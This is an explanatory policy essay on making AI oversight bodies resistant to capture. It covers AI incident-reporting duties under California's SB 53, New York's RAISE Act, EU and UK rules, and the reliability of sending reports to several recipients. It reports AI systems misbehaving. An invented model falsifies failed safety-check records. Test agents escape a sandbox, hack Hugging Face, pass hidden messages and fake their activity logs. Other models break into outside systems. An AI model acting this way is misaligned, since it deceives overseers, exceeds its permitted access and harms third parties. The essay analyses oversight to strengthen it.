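# Design proposals for capture-resistant AI oversight institutions

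## What capture is and how it stops errors from being corrected

An AI oversight body is an organisation that checks the companies building advanced AI systems, or the government departments using them, and tries to get mistakes corrected. Some are public agencies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Others are private groups that companies allow to examine their work. Such a body is captured when it is controlled or distorted by those it exists to check. A company can capture its regulator, and a government can capture its own agency.

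Much of the less alarmed thinking about AI depends on oversight bodies working. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society can adapt to AI much as it adapted to earlier technologies, by correcting harms as they appear. This is reasonable if somebody notices the harms and has the standing to get them fixed, but much less so if the people responsible for a harm can stop others from detecting or reporting it. The design problem is therefore how to build oversight bodies that keep noticing, publishing and correcting harms when a developer or a government wants them to stop.

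### The oversight chain

An invented company, Marlow AI, makes a model that schedules maintenance for water utilities. An engineer reading test logs notices that the model sometimes edits the record of a safety check it failed so that it appears to have passed. She reports this to her managers, and the company files a report with a public agency. An official receives the report and hands it to an analyst, who asks for the logs, reruns the test and judges the fault to be serious. The agency publishes the finding so that the utilities and other developers can look for the same behaviour. Someone with authority then orders Marlow to withdraw the model until the fault is fixed. Noticing, reporting, receiving, judging, publishing and acting make up the oversight chain.

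Someone who wants the fault to stay hidden can break this chain at any step. Marlow can restrict the logs to a handful of people so that the engineer never sees them. If she does, Marlow can fire her, and her colleagues will learn not to report faults. A ministry that does not want the report can cut the receiving office's budget until nobody there has time to open it, or replace the agency's director before the analyst finishes. The ministry can also classify the finding as secret, and Marlow can similarly suppress it by claiming trade secrecy and threatening to sue. Even after the finding is published, the fault goes uncorrected if the only official who can order a withdrawal declines to do so.

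Because every step has to work, correction can easily fail even without malice. If each of the six steps succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, a fault would be corrected only about 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). An adversary can prevent correction by blocking just one step, and the early steps are the most attractive targets because blocking them leaves so little trace. If the engineer never saw the logs, nobody outside Marlow knows that there was anything to find, whereas a classified report still has readers and a dismissed director can still give interviews.

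A captured body may also be worse than none. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, which had created the first federal railroad regulator. He reasoned that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would favor the railroads more as it aged. Carpenter and Moss (2014) reprint the letter in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* but caution that it records what one interested lawyer expected and is not evidence of what the commission later did. The danger Olney described is still real, because utilities will stop checking Marlow's model themselves once an agency tells them it is sound.

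### Telling capture from incompetence and disagreement

The idea of capture comes from economics. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire their regulation, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. He treated the state's power to compel people, which no firm has, as a resource that firms compete to use. An industry will often prefer control over the entry of rivals to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. Stigler cited the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and interstate trucking, where the number of licensed carriers fell steadily while the freight they hauled grew immensely.

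Later writers firmly attached the phrase "regulatory capture" to Stigler, but he never used it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. He also claimed too much. Even an anniversary essay in ProMarket, the magazine of the University of Chicago centre named after him, puts overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses.

Carpenter and Moss wanted a definition of capture that an investigator could test and find false. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes their definition, which describes capture as the result or process by which regulation, on paper or in practice, consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A single lenient decision would not qualify, nor would a long run of them that the industry did nothing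 to bring about. They think observers diagnose capture far too readily. They compare this to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim quarrelling with his son a few days earlier. The quarrel makes the son a suspect but is not enough to convict him.

This distinguishes capture from incompetence. If the analyst misreads Marlow's logs because nobody trained her, and Marlow had no hand in that, the agency is incompetent but not captured. An incompetent agency will probably err in both directions, sometimes raising false alarms, whereas a captured one will err in its captor's favour. The distinction is less clear when a company deliberately keeps an agency incompetent by lobbying for a small budget. From outside, capture and incompetence can look the same for years.

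Open disagreement over policy is not capture. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has argued that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI" (the DMV is the American driving-licence office, known for its long queues). According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he expects models to wait in line for approval while China accepts no such limits. He would rather discipline companies through product liability than through an approval regime, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Even if he is wrong on both points, he makes the case in public, where others can answer it and Congress can vote on it. The disagreement would become capture if officials who shared his view suppressed relevant test results.

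Any such definition is weak because it relies on "the public interest", which people define to suit themselves. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. Capture then happens when special interests push policy away from what the law intended, and it can be weak, intermediate or strong. This works tolerably well when the captor is a company but badly when it is a government, which can rewrite the statute, or leave it in place and appoint people who will not apply it. Carpenter and Moss's wording excludes this case, since it mentions only the industry's interests. Yet governments buy AI models, promote the firms that make them and employ the officials who test them, so they too have errors they would prefer to keep quiet. The better test for capture by a government is whether the oversight body can still find and publish facts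 that ministers dislike, whatever the statute currently says.

### Evidence of industry influence on AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was the first careful study of how AI companies influence their regulators. It drew on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024: two with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with policy experts in Europe. The interviewer showed each person a table of possible channels of influence, asked what was missing, and then asked which channels mattered most in AI policy.

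Agenda-setting, which the study defines as steering which problems policymakers think about and which measures and standards they use to judge them, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13, and academic capture, where companies shape research that later reaches policymakers, in 10. Information management, the selective release or withholding of what a company knows, came up in 9. Of the four, it bears most directly on the oversight chain because it happens before officials receive any report.

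Most of the interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already in a state of capture, and none thought companies were then trying to capture the structure of the agencies. The majority feared weak regulation or none. These are informed opinions, but they come from a small group picked partly for convenience. The group excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, which removes an obvious bias but also the people who would know most. The interviews also predate nearly all the law in question. In early 2024, the US, the UK and the EU were enforcing no rules on general-purpose AI.

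In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to retaliation against whistleblowers, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a pool that researchers had collected because the stories concerned capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw. The final tally was 249 instances, with 79 in the hand-collected set and 170 in the Reuters set. Only 11 of the Reuters articles contained none.

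The total is less informative than the details behind it. On first reading, the two annotators chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35; they settled the differences by discussion. Lobbying appears in 40% of the hand-collected articles and 3% of the Reuters ones, so the result depends heavily on which articles were chosen. The list of mechanisms is also broad. It includes "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", which Carpenter and Moss would not count as capture unless a regulator had changed course as a result. The ten high-profile cases of people moving between government and industry may be more informative. In four of them, an official held a stake in a company while in office.

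Neither study can establish cause. Wei and colleagues recorded what experts believe, and Birhane and colleagues recorded what journalists reported. Birhane and colleagues explicitly say that their results do not measure any effect on regulatory outcomes. To show capture, one would need to know what the regulator would have done without industry influence. Even when influence is clear, it can be unclear whether the public was harmed. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes such a case from May 2026, in which people disagree about whether the order would have served the public.

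### The charge that safety rules are themselves capture

Many people in the technology industry use "capture" for nearly the opposite worry. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for federal legislation on the most advanced models (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Sacks called it obvious "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen (2026), *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). His argument concerns fixed costs. A $5 million audit would cost a company with $10 billion in annual revenue 0.05% of that revenue, but it would cost a startup with $10 million half. A rule that requires the same audit of both can therefore drive the startup out of business and leave the large company with fewer rivals, as Stigler would have predicted.

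The charge has good precedents. The economist Sam Peltzman observed that established firms can find the money to prove a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and that the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 drove out many smaller banks (summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Both sets of rules may still do more good than harm. The largest AI labs already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a certification process would require, as Axios noted in *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). People who don't oppose regulation share the suspicion too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) considers an unregulated race likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but still doubts that the industry should police itself, least of all on a plan from the company that is winning.

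The existing state laws do try to spare small firms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their burdens on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei cites both as models, though Lawfare notes that startups dispute how well small firms fare. Sacks's position is narrower than his slogan. In October 2026 he wrote that some ideas in a bill he attributed to Anthropic could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He objected to the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, which he thought would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has also conceded that Anthropic's motive may be ideology rather than the exclusion of competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot* (2026).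 That concession matters because Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent.

Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews mentioned companies using AI policy against competitors, and one economist thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The interviews took place in early 2024, and the laws now under discussion are more demanding. Wei and colleagues also note that some accusations of capture come from companies that would benefit from them. This caution applies to investors in startups as much as to large labs.

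A company's lobbying can help show which of the two accusations fits it. A company that wants to keep rivals out should press for low thresholds and few exemptions, while one that wants to escape oversight should press for high thresholds, carve-outs and a poorly funded agency. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that favour regulation in public are much less keen in private, so what a company asks for in private drafts and meetings is better evidence than its essays.

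Once a law is in force, records of who enters the market and who pays can show more about whose interests it serves. Stigler gives the example of the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, ostensibly to protect the roads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Road damage cannot explain that difference. Comparing all 48 states, Stigler found that limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where rail hauls were longer, which made trucks less of a threat to the railroads. Limits were also looser where the roads were better, so the rules served a public purpose as well as private interests.

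AI safety law could easily turn out the same way, so both accusations can be true. For correcting errors, it matters more whether inspectors working under such a law ever find against the company that helped write it. Entry barriers still matter somewhat, because with fewer developers there are fewer places where someone outside Marlow might discover the same fault by chance, and a government that depends on two or three suppliers will hesitate to punish one.

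### Three hostile cases

A proposal for resisting capture is only as good as its performance against a hostile actor, meaning one that wants an error to stay uncorrected and will use its powers to keep it that way. A company three weeks from a product launch may be hostile in this sense without being malicious.

When the developer is hostile and the government is honest, the danger is mostly at the start of the chain. The developer controls the logs, the test environment and the careers of nearly everyone who understands the model. It can choose its outside examiners and write their contracts. It can also lobby, sue and hire away officials. But it cannot dismiss a public servant, classify a document or stop a rival from finding the same fault, and a court can force it to hand over records once somebody knows to ask for them.

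A hostile government may oppose disclosing a fault that the developer is willing to disclose, perhaps because the army already uses the model or a minister has vouched for it. The government can cut budgets, replace directors, impose secrecy, prosecute leakers and decline to enforce its own law. It can also rename and redirect a testing institute that it owns; the American one, now called CAISSI, has been renamed twice since June 2025. It also has power over the company. In June 2026 The Next Web (2026) reported that AI firms were afraid even to ask the White House to clarify how it was approving model releases, because lobbying too hard might bring export controls or other retaliation. A government has much less control over foreign agencies and people who already have the facts. The US federal government also has limited control over state officials, unless a federal law displaces state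 law.

When the two work together, each makes up for what the other lacks. Marlow keeps the logs to itself and the agency does not ask for them. If the engineer goes to the agency anyway, it can pass her name back to Marlow. A government that wants its country to lead in AI and a company that wants to ship its model both have reason enough to ignore the fault at the same time, even without conspiring. The fault then becomes known only through people or institutions that neither can easily dismiss or pay, such as a judge with tenure, a foreign safety institute, a newspaper, or a former employee who kept a copy of the logs.

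## Duties to report AI incidents

Marlow's engineer has told her managers about the doctored safety checks, and unless a law requires them to report it, they can choose not to tell anyone outside the company. A reporting duty removes that choice for certain events. Its effect depends on which events trigger it, who must report, to whom and by when, what the report must contain, how much becomes public, and the penalty for not reporting. Anyone who wants a weak duty needs to soften only one of these. The trigger is the obvious choice, because the company never has to report an event that falls outside it.

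California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, was the first American law to impose such a duty on frontier developers.

### What SB 53 makes reportable

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the duty falls on anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That is ten times the threshold Sacks objected to in the federal bill. The developer's revenue makes no difference to the duty, though it does to the penalty. Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

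1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to draw out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

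A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

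These thresholds are high. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's best model, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone got hurt. An AI agent could do $900 million of damage to a hospital chain's computers without triggering the duty if no patient was harmed. The same statute's chapter on employees is slightly broader because its definition includes weight theft that leads only to property damage.

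The deception category is the only one that needs no victim, and it is also the vaguest. Suppose Marlow's model were large enough for the law to cover. The model hid failed checks from its developer during a test of maintenance scheduling that was not designed to provoke deception. It is a matter of opinion whether this demonstrates a materially increased risk of killing more than 50 people. A worried engineer might think so, because the customers are water utilities, but Marlow's lawyers would probably disagree. Marlow decides first whether to report, and if it decides not to, the state may never learn about the incident.

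According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. These changes weakened the parts that a hostile developer would most want weakened, but one bill narrowed in the open is not capture on Carpenter and Moss's definition.

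### Deadlines, secrecy and penalties

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also responds to wildfires and earthquakes. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Both reporting deadlines run from discovery, so a developer that monitors its models badly gets more time than one that monitors them well. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case in which a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained about the delay, but Anthropic would have been well within a 15-day deadline that ran from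 discovery.

The state's form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The act does not require the developer to send logs, identify a cause or describe a fix, although the developer may amend the report later.

The emergency office, Cal OES, runs an online portal where both developers and members of the public can report incidents. It must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's reports is optional. Cal OES or the attorney general can pass developers' reports on to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering trade secrets and security.

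The public sees almost none of this information because the reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so journalists cannot obtain them through a records request. From January 1, 2027, the emergency office must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California politics, pointed out that readers will not learn which models were involved. A water utility could read that a model had deceived its developer that year without being able to tell whether it was using that model.

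A large frontier developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. Only the attorney general can seek this penalty. For the smallest of these companies, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. Frontier developers with less revenue have the same duty to report, but the act sets no fine for them if they fail to do so.

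### California's first hard case

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside, moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. They had reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

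Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency office, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

The law's exclusion for tests applies only to the deception category, and only when the test was designed to draw out deception. OpenAI's test was designed to draw out hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it. KQED is therefore mistaken in saying that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. The hack fell outside the other three categories because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

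The deception category is less clear-cut than Snow suggested. Mission Local reports that, according to an outside investigation by the AI research groups METR and Redwood Research, the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the hidden message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring, so the state's position must depend on the last condition, that the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The investigators published in late August, after Snow had testified. If OpenAI had not shared its logs, there would have been little evidence to question his conclusion.

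Several of those involved now want a wider duty to report. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. In November the state's Government Operations Agency recommended expanding incident reporting and letting the state order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are recommendations, and the law still requires reports only for the four categories of incident.

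### New York, Brussels and London

New York's legislature originally passed a broader reporting trigger. Its RAISE Act covered theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting without a user's request. The event had to give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to have been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it largely in California's language, as CalMatters noted. On the terms she announced, developers must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred, to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The 72-hour deadline was already in the original version, but much of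 that version's coverage of near misses appears to be gone.

The EU's AI Act counts an incident as serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Property damage has no billion-dollar floor. Companies whose general-purpose models pose what the act calls systemic risk must report such incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (A separate duty covers makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, who report to national regulators.)

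A voluntary Code of Practice supplies the deadlines for companies that sign it, including Anthropic and OpenAI. A first report is due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Signatories must describe the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. They must also check the news, research papers and incident databases for harm involving their models, and give outsiders a clear way to report it. This partly closes the gap left by California, where the reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident.

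Reporting AI incidents is not mandatory in Britain. On September 4, 2026, Chi Onwurah, the chair of Parliament's science committee, asked the minister for AI what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face hack (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, the minister told Parliament about new spending and security guidance but described no duty to report (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). On November 18, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten critical gaps in the country's AI safety framework and called on the government to close them, though ministers can reject its advice (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). The committee noted that the UK's safety institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose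 incidents.

The US federal government has so far relied on guidance. In October 2026 three agencies published voluntary practices focused on the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. As Hoefer explains, an event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the developer, and the guidance has a separate category for near misses. The White House's AI task force has also said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but Congress has not passed a law requiring this.

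| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; or deception of the developer that shows greater catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Starts January 1, 2027 | Largely California's | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
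| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force; Code binds only signatories | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| US federal guidance | Voluntary | Control incidents and near misses | None binding | NIST, NSA and CISA (the federal standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies) |
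| UK committee proposal | Not law | For Parliament to define | For Parliament to define | For Parliament to define |

### Whether Anthropic had to report its four break-ins

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

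Under SB 53, no report appears to have been due for any of the four incidents. The models broke into other people's systems, but nobody stole or tampered with the models' own weights. No known death, injury or billion-dollar loss followed. Loss of control may be a fair description of the incidents, but that category also requires an injury. The deception category is the only one that does not require a victim, and it did not apply because, according to Anthropic, the models hid nothing from the company. Anthropic may well be right, but its reading of its own logs settled whether the category applied. Mission Local also reports that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic or similar ones at Meta.

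New York's act was not yet in force. If its triggers match California's, it would have led to the same answer, with less time to reach it. The version the legislature first passed might well have required reports, since models that enter third parties' systems because of a misconfigured test are good evidence of a failure of controls.

The argument that companies must report the break-ins is strongest under EU law. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident probably does not cover them unless they did serious harm to property. But the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including cyberattacks, and breaking into another organisation's systems is a cyberattack by any ordinary standard. Someone must still judge whether each breach was serious, and it is less clear that the duties cover an unreleased test version, because the Act applies to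 models on the EU market. EU officials must keep companies' reports confidential, so outsiders can't easily check how a company resolved either question.

Britain had no duty to report such incidents. The committee wrote in its summary that agents breaking out of test environments have damaged trust in AI. If Parliament required reports only for death or injury, the new duty would not cover those events. The American guidance fits the four incidents better than any of the statutes. The four look like control incidents, although one could argue that people had broken the barrier before the models crossed it, in which case the incidents would at least be near misses. But Anthropic did not have to follow the guidance, which came out after all four disclosures.

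Thresholds based on harm can make the duty to report depend on luck. In the case of the malicious package, California requires no report if nobody installs it, but gives Anthropic 15 days to report if a hospital installs it, a ventilator fails and a patient is hurt. The model's actions and the mistake in the test are the same either way. If only an injury triggers the duty, the state first learns of a fault after it has done the damage that oversight was supposed to prevent.

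### What companies have filed so far

California has not yet published a count of critical safety incident reports. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of official reports, lists the first annual report as due on January 1, 2027, with none yet filed. The count may well be zero. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A low count would be hard to interpret because it could mean that few incidents occurred, that few met the reporting threshold, or that companies did not report them.

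The state's main action so far has been over the hack itself. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena around the start of October, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued on November 16. He alleges that a lack of safeguards led to the attack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes him calling the attack "entirely foreseeable." A claim that OpenAI had unlawfully failed to report the hack would face an obvious difficulty, since the state's own emergency office had told legislators that no report was due.

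### The case against reporting more

A lower threshold would bring in a larger but manageable number of reports. Critics reasonably worry that the important ones would get lost, but if five developers each filed 40 near misses a week, a dozen full-time analysts could read all 10,400 reports a year at two hours each. The emergency office may not have a dozen people who understand AI agents, which would be a reason to hire more.

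It is better to treat near misses differently from disasters. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, proposes mandatory reports for a defined class of incidents and voluntary ones for the rest. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a voluntary hub that would also accept reports of hazards, which are situations likely to cause harm that has not yet happened. But a hostile developer will not report voluntarily. A mandatory short form for near misses, with a full investigation required only for the worst cases, would be harder to evade than voluntary reporting and would still limit the analysts' workload.

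Legal exposure is a more serious objection. Hoefer notes that a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. OpenAI disclosed the hack and let outside investigators in, and within months the state sued it. Lawyers at other companies might conclude that their companies should write down as little as possible.

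For decades, the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the Federation of American Scientists takes as a model, has collected confidential reports from pilots and controllers about mistakes and close calls. NASA, which cannot fine anyone, runs the system and removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator waives penalties for inadvertent violations that people report within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine safety-critical industries, treats whether reports go to a regulator or a non-regulator as one of the main design decisions.

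The analogy with pilots who report their mistakes is imperfect, because a pilot is protecting a licence and an AI company is protecting a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If immunity covered the conduct as well as the report, a hostile developer could file early and escape liability for whatever it had done. A sensible limit would bar courts from using the report as evidence but let them use the underlying logs, so that companies could report candidly and still be held liable for negligence.

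The remaining worry is that reports will leak. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw, and a detailed account of it would have been valuable to criminals until someone fixed it. Confidential filing, which SB 53 provides, is a good answer to that worry. But SB 53's exemption from records requests has no end date, even though a flaw is no longer dangerous to describe once engineers have repaired it everywhere. Publishing each report after a fixed delay, with technical details removed where necessary, would meet the security concern while withholding much less from the public. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The utilities that run Marlow's model need some of that information too.

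### A duty with one recipient

Suppose Marlow must report to one state office, on SB 53's terms, and would rather not. An honest office can review any report it receives and pass it on, so Marlow's best tactic is to make sure that no report is due. It can monitor its models loosely and discover little, or it can decide that the doctored safety checks do not demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk. If it does have to file, it can write three vague sentences. A $1 million fine will deter few people at a company of that size. An outsider harmed by the fault can submit a report through the public portal, as Hugging Face could have done, but the office does not have to read it.

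If the developer is honest but the government is hostile, the government receives a full report and does not share it. California's emergency office answers to the governor. A governor who had vouched for Marlow's model could keep the report hidden without falsifying anything, because the law keeps it from the public and lets the office decide whether anyone else should see it. Marlow could still make the fault public if it were willing to anger the governor. Under a hostile federal government, an agency that had bought the model could try to write secrecy into the contract, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The act also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

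Making a safety institute the only recipient would also mean that it alone received reports about its own incidents. In 2026, an AI agent that the UK's institute was testing went beyond what its operators intended. According to Narayan, the institute stopped the work, investigated and published the results. It deserves credit for that, but a less scrupulous institute, or one with a nervous minister, could have kept the incident secret.

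If Marlow and the government both want to keep the fault quiet, they can do so legally. Marlow files its three sentences on the fifteenth day. The office reviews them, decides not to forward them and adds one to the total in its next annual report. Marlow can then truthfully tell the utilities that it has reported everything the law requires, and they keep using the model. Hugging Face noticed that somebody had broken in, but when a fault appears only in the developer's own logs, no victim can notice it until a pump fails.

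## Sending reports to more than one recipient

If Marlow's report goes to a single office, whoever controls that office can bury it. If copies also go to a state attorney general and a safety institute abroad, someone who wants to bury the report has to silence all three before any of them publishes. Each recipient can also expose another's inaction. An agency will hesitate to tell a newspaper that it knows of no trouble with the model when two other offices hold the same dated report. This check works only if the recipients know about one another, so every copy should list them all.

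Adding recipients makes only the middle steps of the oversight chain more reliable, namely receiving the report, judging it and publishing the finding. In the earlier example, each step worked 90% of the time and the whole chain worked about 53% of the time. With one recipient, at least one of the three middle steps fails about 27% of the time. If three recipients carry out those steps independently, all three recipients fail only about 2% of the time (0.271 cubed), and the whole chain succeeds about 71% of the time. No number of recipients could raise that above about 73%, because somebody still has to notice the fault, report it and act on the finding.

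### What a shared weakness does to the odds

That calculation assumes that the recipients fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose each of three recipients has a 0.3 chance of losing, ignoring or suppressing a report. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or about one report in 37.

Now suppose that half of each recipient's risk comes from something they have in common, such as a president who can give orders to all of them. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The president gives such an order with probability 0.15, and the report is then lost everywhere. Otherwise, each recipient can still fail for its own reasons. To keep each one's total risk at 0.3, the chance of such a private failure must be 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.176. All three then fail privately with probability 0.176³, or about 0.0055. The overall chance of losing the report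 is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.0055, or about 0.15, which is nearly six times the figure for independent recipients.

Adding more recipients of the same kind hardly helps. Ten agencies under the same president would still lose the report 15% of the time. Two recipients with much less in common would lose it about 10.5% of the time, if the shared cause accounted for only a tenth of each one's risk. Even these figures underestimate the risk when somebody is trying to bury the report, because they assume that a common cause strikes by chance, while a hostile government would look for one and use it.

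Recipients should therefore differ in who appoints them, who funds them and who can sue them. If one minister appoints all three directors, a single reshuffle can remove them all. One committee can cut their funding if the three offices share a budget, and one injunction could stop them all from publishing if Marlow can take them to the same court. A secrecy rule that covers every copy of a report also removes most of the benefit of having three recipients, because none of them may publish it.

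### Why silence costs more when regulators hold different evidence

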